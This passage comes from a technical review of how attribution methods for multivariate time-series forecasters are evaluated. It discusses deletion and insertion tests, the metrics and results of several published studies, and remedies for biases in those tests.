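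Results can also change from one simulated system to another. On the Lorenz-96 simulation, the recurrent network cLSTM had an AUROC of 0.958 for finding links when the constant that drives the system was 10, and 0.661 when it was 40. TCDF was the best of six methods on simulated brain signals but found no links between species in the predator-prey data. Marcinkevičs and Vogt also chose each model's settings by how well it recovered the true links, which is impossible when the links are unknown.

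The four-channel test also simplifies. Its data are normally distributed, so the formula for conditional values is exact, but it would not be for channels such as a holiday flag or a rain gauge. The test also includes every cause of the target as a channel, apart from random noise. Real data may omit an important cause, as with the unmeasured rain that made a stream appear to drive a river.

An analyst can make the test more realistic by adding an artificial channel to real data. For the German grid load, where the explanations were checked only against domain knowledge, the analyst could invent a series of pulses, add 50 megawatts to the load three hours after each pulse, and retrain the forecaster. The other channels keep their real correlations, and repeating the test with smaller effects shows how small an effect the method can still find. The test covers only the invented channel, so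 the attributions for temperature and past load still can't be checked against a known answer.

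## What do deletion tests show when the true dependencies are unknown?

With most real data, nobody knows which channels drive the target, so there is no reference answer for the attributions. We can still check whether the inputs that a method ranks highly have a large effect on the trained forecaster. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) sets out such a check, the deletion test, for a time-series classifier. The same steps work for a forecaster:

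1. Rank the inputs once, using the attribution method.
2. Choose a replacement for hidden inputs, such as zeros or the training mean.
3. Hide the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on, running the model each time.
4. Plot the change against the fraction hidden and summarize the curve by its area.
5. Repeat with a random ranking and with the method's own ranking reversed.

In the demand example, the correct ranking is station A, demand, station B. Hiding the channels in that order moves the forecast from 114 to 106, then to 100, where it stays after station B is hidden. The average change from the original forecast is 12, compared with 6.7 for the reversed order and 9.3 for random orders.

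An insertion test starts with every input hidden and restores the top-ranked inputs first. *READ* (2026), a study of video models, points out that deleting the least relevant inputs first leaves the same inputs visible. An insertion test therefore provides no information beyond a deletion test run in that order with the same replacement rule.

Both tests use only the ranking. Bars of 8, 6 and 0 would get the same score as bars of 80, 1 and 0, so a good result does not show that the bars in a plot have the right lengths.

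### Change in the forecast or growth in the error

Suppose demand turns out to be 104. Hiding station A moves the forecast from 114 to 106 and reduces the squared error from 100 to 4. Station A then appears important if the test measures change in the forecast, but harmful if it measures growth in the error. The test should therefore measure the same quantity that the attribution divides among the inputs. Kim and Park calculate contributions to the forecast but judge them by growth in the error, so a correct attribution can score lower whenever an input made the forecast worse.

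Kechyn measured the change in the forecast for 30 series of grocery sales. The attribution order beat random order by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion, and both gaps were statistically significant. But the standard deviations of these gaps across series were 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution order would do worse than random order for about a fifth of series on deletion and a quarter on insertion.

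The ranking also seems to come from a SHAP estimator that scores single positions. Kechyn's contribution scores for trend, season and promotion come from a different calculation that reveals these groups in one fixed order, so the test does not directly support those scores.

### An early evaluation for multivariate forecasters

Ozyegen and colleagues adapted the deletion test to multivariate forecasting in 2020 with two metrics, both of which measure change in the forecast. The first is the average change from hiding the top 1 to $K$ cells:

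$$\text{AOPCR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(X) - E\big[f(X_{\setminus 1:k})\big]\Big)$$

Here $X_{\setminus 1:k}$ is the input with its top $k$ cells replaced by random draws from the same channels, and $K$ is 10. The second metric, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), is the share of cells that must be hidden to move the forecast by 10%. Both metrics were calculated separately for cells that raise the forecast and cells that lower it.

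They tested three forecasters (a simple neural network, a recurrent network and boosted trees) on household electricity use and drugstore sales. The table shows the recurrent network's results on the electricity data for cells that raise the forecast.

| Ranking method | AOPCR (higher is better) | APT (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.114 | 14.1% |
| Replacing a cell with its global mean | 0.086 | 13.0% |
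| Replacing a cell with its local mean | 0.069 | 13.2% |
| Random | 0.000 | 52.3% |

SHAP did best on the first metric and worst of the three real methods on the second. The first metric covers only the top 10 of about 1,000 cells, while the second depends on the order of the top 130 or more. Ozyegen and colleagues conclude that the two metrics need not agree and recommend the first for finding a fixed number of top inputs.

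The 10% threshold can also be impossible to reach, depending on the replacement values. In the demand example, a 10% fall from 114 is 11.4, so demand and station A both have to be hidden. If the replacement values came from the same hour yesterday, hiding everything would lower the forecast by only 3.2, and no ranking could reach the threshold. The metric then assigns 100% to every ranking, even a perfect one.

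Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2021), in *Evaluation of interpretability methods for multivariate time series forecasting*, extended the comparison to Walmart sales and the blood glucose of diabetes patients. SHAP was best for the boosted trees on all four datasets, but no method was best in every case. Replacing cells with their local mean sometimes did worse than a random ranking. Explanations of less accurate forecasters also tended to score worse, so we can't fairly compare attribution methods tested on different forecasters.

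### What a pass means in NVExplain

*NVExplain* applies a pass-or-fail deletion test to each of the 72 steps forecast by MOMENT, a time-series foundation model. It ranks the latest 128 lags and replaces the top-ranked ones with each channel's mean. A step passes if the forecast changes by at least a minimum percentage and the change exceeds the change from hiding random and bottom-ranked lags by a set margin. The pass rate is the share of steps that pass.

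| Dataset | Random | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, flow version | NVExplain, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.9% | 21.8% | 83.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 13.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0% | 15.6% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 67.1% | 50.6% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 64.8% | 96.3% | 72.1% |

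TimeSHAP beat integrated gradients on two datasets and lost to it on the other two, so the results favour neither method overall. A pass rate of 99.1% means that hiding the chosen lags had a large enough effect at nearly every forecast step, not that 99.1% of the explanation is correct. The test ranks lags rather than channels, so it gives no evidence about which channel matters.

The last two columns are the paper's own methods, and the flow version came first or tied for first on three datasets. It scores lags by how much the model's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward:

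$$S(j,h) = w_h(0)\,m_{t-1} + w_h(1)\,m_{t-2} + \dots + w_h(j-1)\,m_{t-j}$$

Here $m$ is the size of each change and $w_h$ is a positive weight that shrinks with age. No term can be negative, so the score cannot fall as $j$ increases, and the formula ranks the lags in order of time whatever the data. As written, it gives the oldest lags the highest scores, but in the published map for the weather data, recent lags have the most weight. Either way, if the code follows the formula, the order is the same in every window. A fixed rule that ranks lags by age would then get the same pass rates without access to the model, and it would be a much more useful control than a random ranking.

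The attention results show why the reversed order matters. On ETTh1, hiding the lags with the largest attention weights changed the forecast by an average of 0.229, about twice the 0.115 for random lags. But hiding the lags with the smallest weights changed it even more, by 0.316. This may be because neighbouring hours get similar weights, so both attention orders hide runs of consecutive hours, while the random order hides scattered hours that the forecaster can infer from their neighbours. A fairer random control would hide runs of similar length.

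### TempShap's advantage under one replacement rule

Zhao and colleagues measured growth in the error. They hid cells in steps of 10% and recorded how much of the forecaster's accuracy remained:

$$U_j = \frac{L_{\text{hidden}} - L_j}{L_{\text{hidden}} - L_{\text{full}}}, \qquad S = \sum_j 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1} - U_j)$$

Here $L_j$ is the squared error after step $j$, $L_{\text{full}}$ is the error with nothing hidden and $L_{\text{hidden}}$ is the error with everything hidden. A higher $S$ means accuracy fell sooner. The cells were ranked on 24 test windows and the rankings were scored on 24 others. This was repeated for 27 training runs, three for each combination of three datasets and three forecasters.

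When hidden cells were replaced with their training means, TempShap's signed ranking beat single-cell removal in 26 of 27 runs and beat PAX-TS in 24. On ETTh1, the methods nearly tied. The reported significance tests treat the 27 runs as independent, although the runs come from only nine combinations of dataset and forecaster.

Ranking by the absolute size of TempShap's values instead beat PAX-TS in only 14 runs, which means that much of the advantage over PAX-TS comes from using the sign. Suppose the baseline forecast is 100 and three readings move it by +4, +4 and −6, giving a forecast of 102 that turns out to be correct. The squared error is 0 with all three readings visible and 4 with all three hidden. TempShap gives the readings values of +8, +8 and −12. The signed ranking hides the two positive readings first, which raises the squared error to 16 and then, with only the −6 left visible,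 to 64. The unsigned ranking hides the −6 first, so the error rises to 36 and then falls to 4. The signed ranking scores 4.0 and the unsigned one 2.6.

Zhao and colleagues then kept the same rankings but filled hidden cells with values predicted from the visible ones. TempShap's signed ranking now beat single-cell removal in only 11 of 27 runs and PAX-TS in 3. The unsigned ranking beat single-cell removal in 21 runs and PAX-TS in 17. Without ETTh1, where hidden values were predicted poorly, the signed ranking still beat single-cell removal in only 5 of 18 runs, so those poor predictions do not explain the reversal.

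The example of the three readings suggests why the advantage could disappear. If the readings always rise and fall together, the conditional rule restores each hidden reading from those still visible. The forecast then stays near 102 until the last reading is hidden, so every deletion order gets about the same score. This does not explain why the signed ranking did worse than the others, a question Zhao and colleagues leave open.

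### When the method and the test hide inputs the same way

The first test hides cells the same way TempShap does, by setting them to their training means. PAX-TS changes readings by at most 10%, so its ranking contains no information about how the forecaster reacts to mean-filled inputs. Single-cell removal also uses the means but hides only one cell at a time, while the test hides 10% to 100% of the cells. TempShap's calculation covers that full range.

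It is reasonable for the test and the method to share a rule if we want to know whether the software has estimated its own quantity well. The method then succeeds largely by definition, as in the loan experiment with marginal Shapley values. The test cannot show that the rule was a good choice, and it favours methods that use that rule.

The match is even closer for IB-Forecast, the forecaster with gates. Closing a gate makes the model treat a patch as if it followed the usual daily pattern, and the test deletes a patch by resetting it to that pattern. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture and the metric "share the same definition of an absent input". Their score is the change in the forecast from hiding the top-ranked inputs minus the change from keeping only those inputs, each divided by the change from hiding everything. IB-Forecast scored 0.95 on ETTh1, 0.92 on ETTm1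 (the same kind of transformer data, recorded every 15 minutes) and 0.85 on weather.

DLinear's attributions, though exact, scored only 0.39, 0.52 and 0.84. Zheng and colleagues explain that DLinear spreads its reliance across the whole window. Suppose 100 cells contribute equally to a forecast and the test selects 20. Hiding those 20 removes 20% of the forecast's departure from baseline, and keeping only them loses 80%, so a perfect attribution scores −0.6. A version of IB-Forecast with every gate open scored 1.0, although its explanation left nothing out. The score therefore depends on both how concentrated the model's reliance is and whether the attribution is correct.

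Other scores can have similar problems. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations check whether contributions add up to the departure from baseline, a test that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass automatically. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes image attributions directly for the insertion and deletion scores. A high score from such a method is weak evidence of anything beyond successful optimization.

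### Partial remedies

Repeating a deletion test with several replacement rules shows whether the result depends on the rule. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, the order of the two best explanation methods changed with the replacement. This check requires researchers to repeat the whole comparison with each rule. Kim and Park found that GroupSegment-SHAP's deletion score on the transformer data fell by only 4.0% when they used zeros instead of means, and by 4.8% when they used noise. But they tried these replacements only on their own method, so we don't know whether it would still rank first.

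Any replacement for the deleted values may also be unrealistic, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that this affects deletion scores for images. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal information. In a temperature series, a flat stretch could likewise reveal a heatwave if the attribution method tends to select heatwaves for removal.

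ROAR, described in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), retrains the model on inputs with the top-ranked cells hidden, so that such inputs are familiar to it. However, the retrained model is a different model, which can make up for a hidden station A by using station B. Ozyegen and colleagues retrained boosted trees on only the ten inputs that SHAP ranked highest, and the trees lost a little accuracy on all four datasets. That suggests the ten inputs contain most of the useful information, but not that the original trees used them in the same way.

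Giving every method the same budget removes some unfair advantages. Kim and Park gave each method the same number of model evaluations and hid the same fraction of cells at each step. Zheng and colleagues also hid equal amounts for every method, but they set that amount using IB-Forecast's own gates, which opened for 14% to 20% of the patches. Scoring the methods at several budgets would show whether that choice affected the comparison.

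A shuffled-weight check compares the attributions before and after randomizing the model's weights, as *READ* does for video. If the ranking hardly changes, it cannot reflect much of what the model learned. The flow version of *NVExplain*, as printed, would fail this check because it ranks lags in order of age whatever the weights are. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

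Repeating the deletion test on retrained forecasters shows whether one method's advantage over another was specific to one training run. The attributions need not match across runs, since equally accurate forecasters can rely on different stations.
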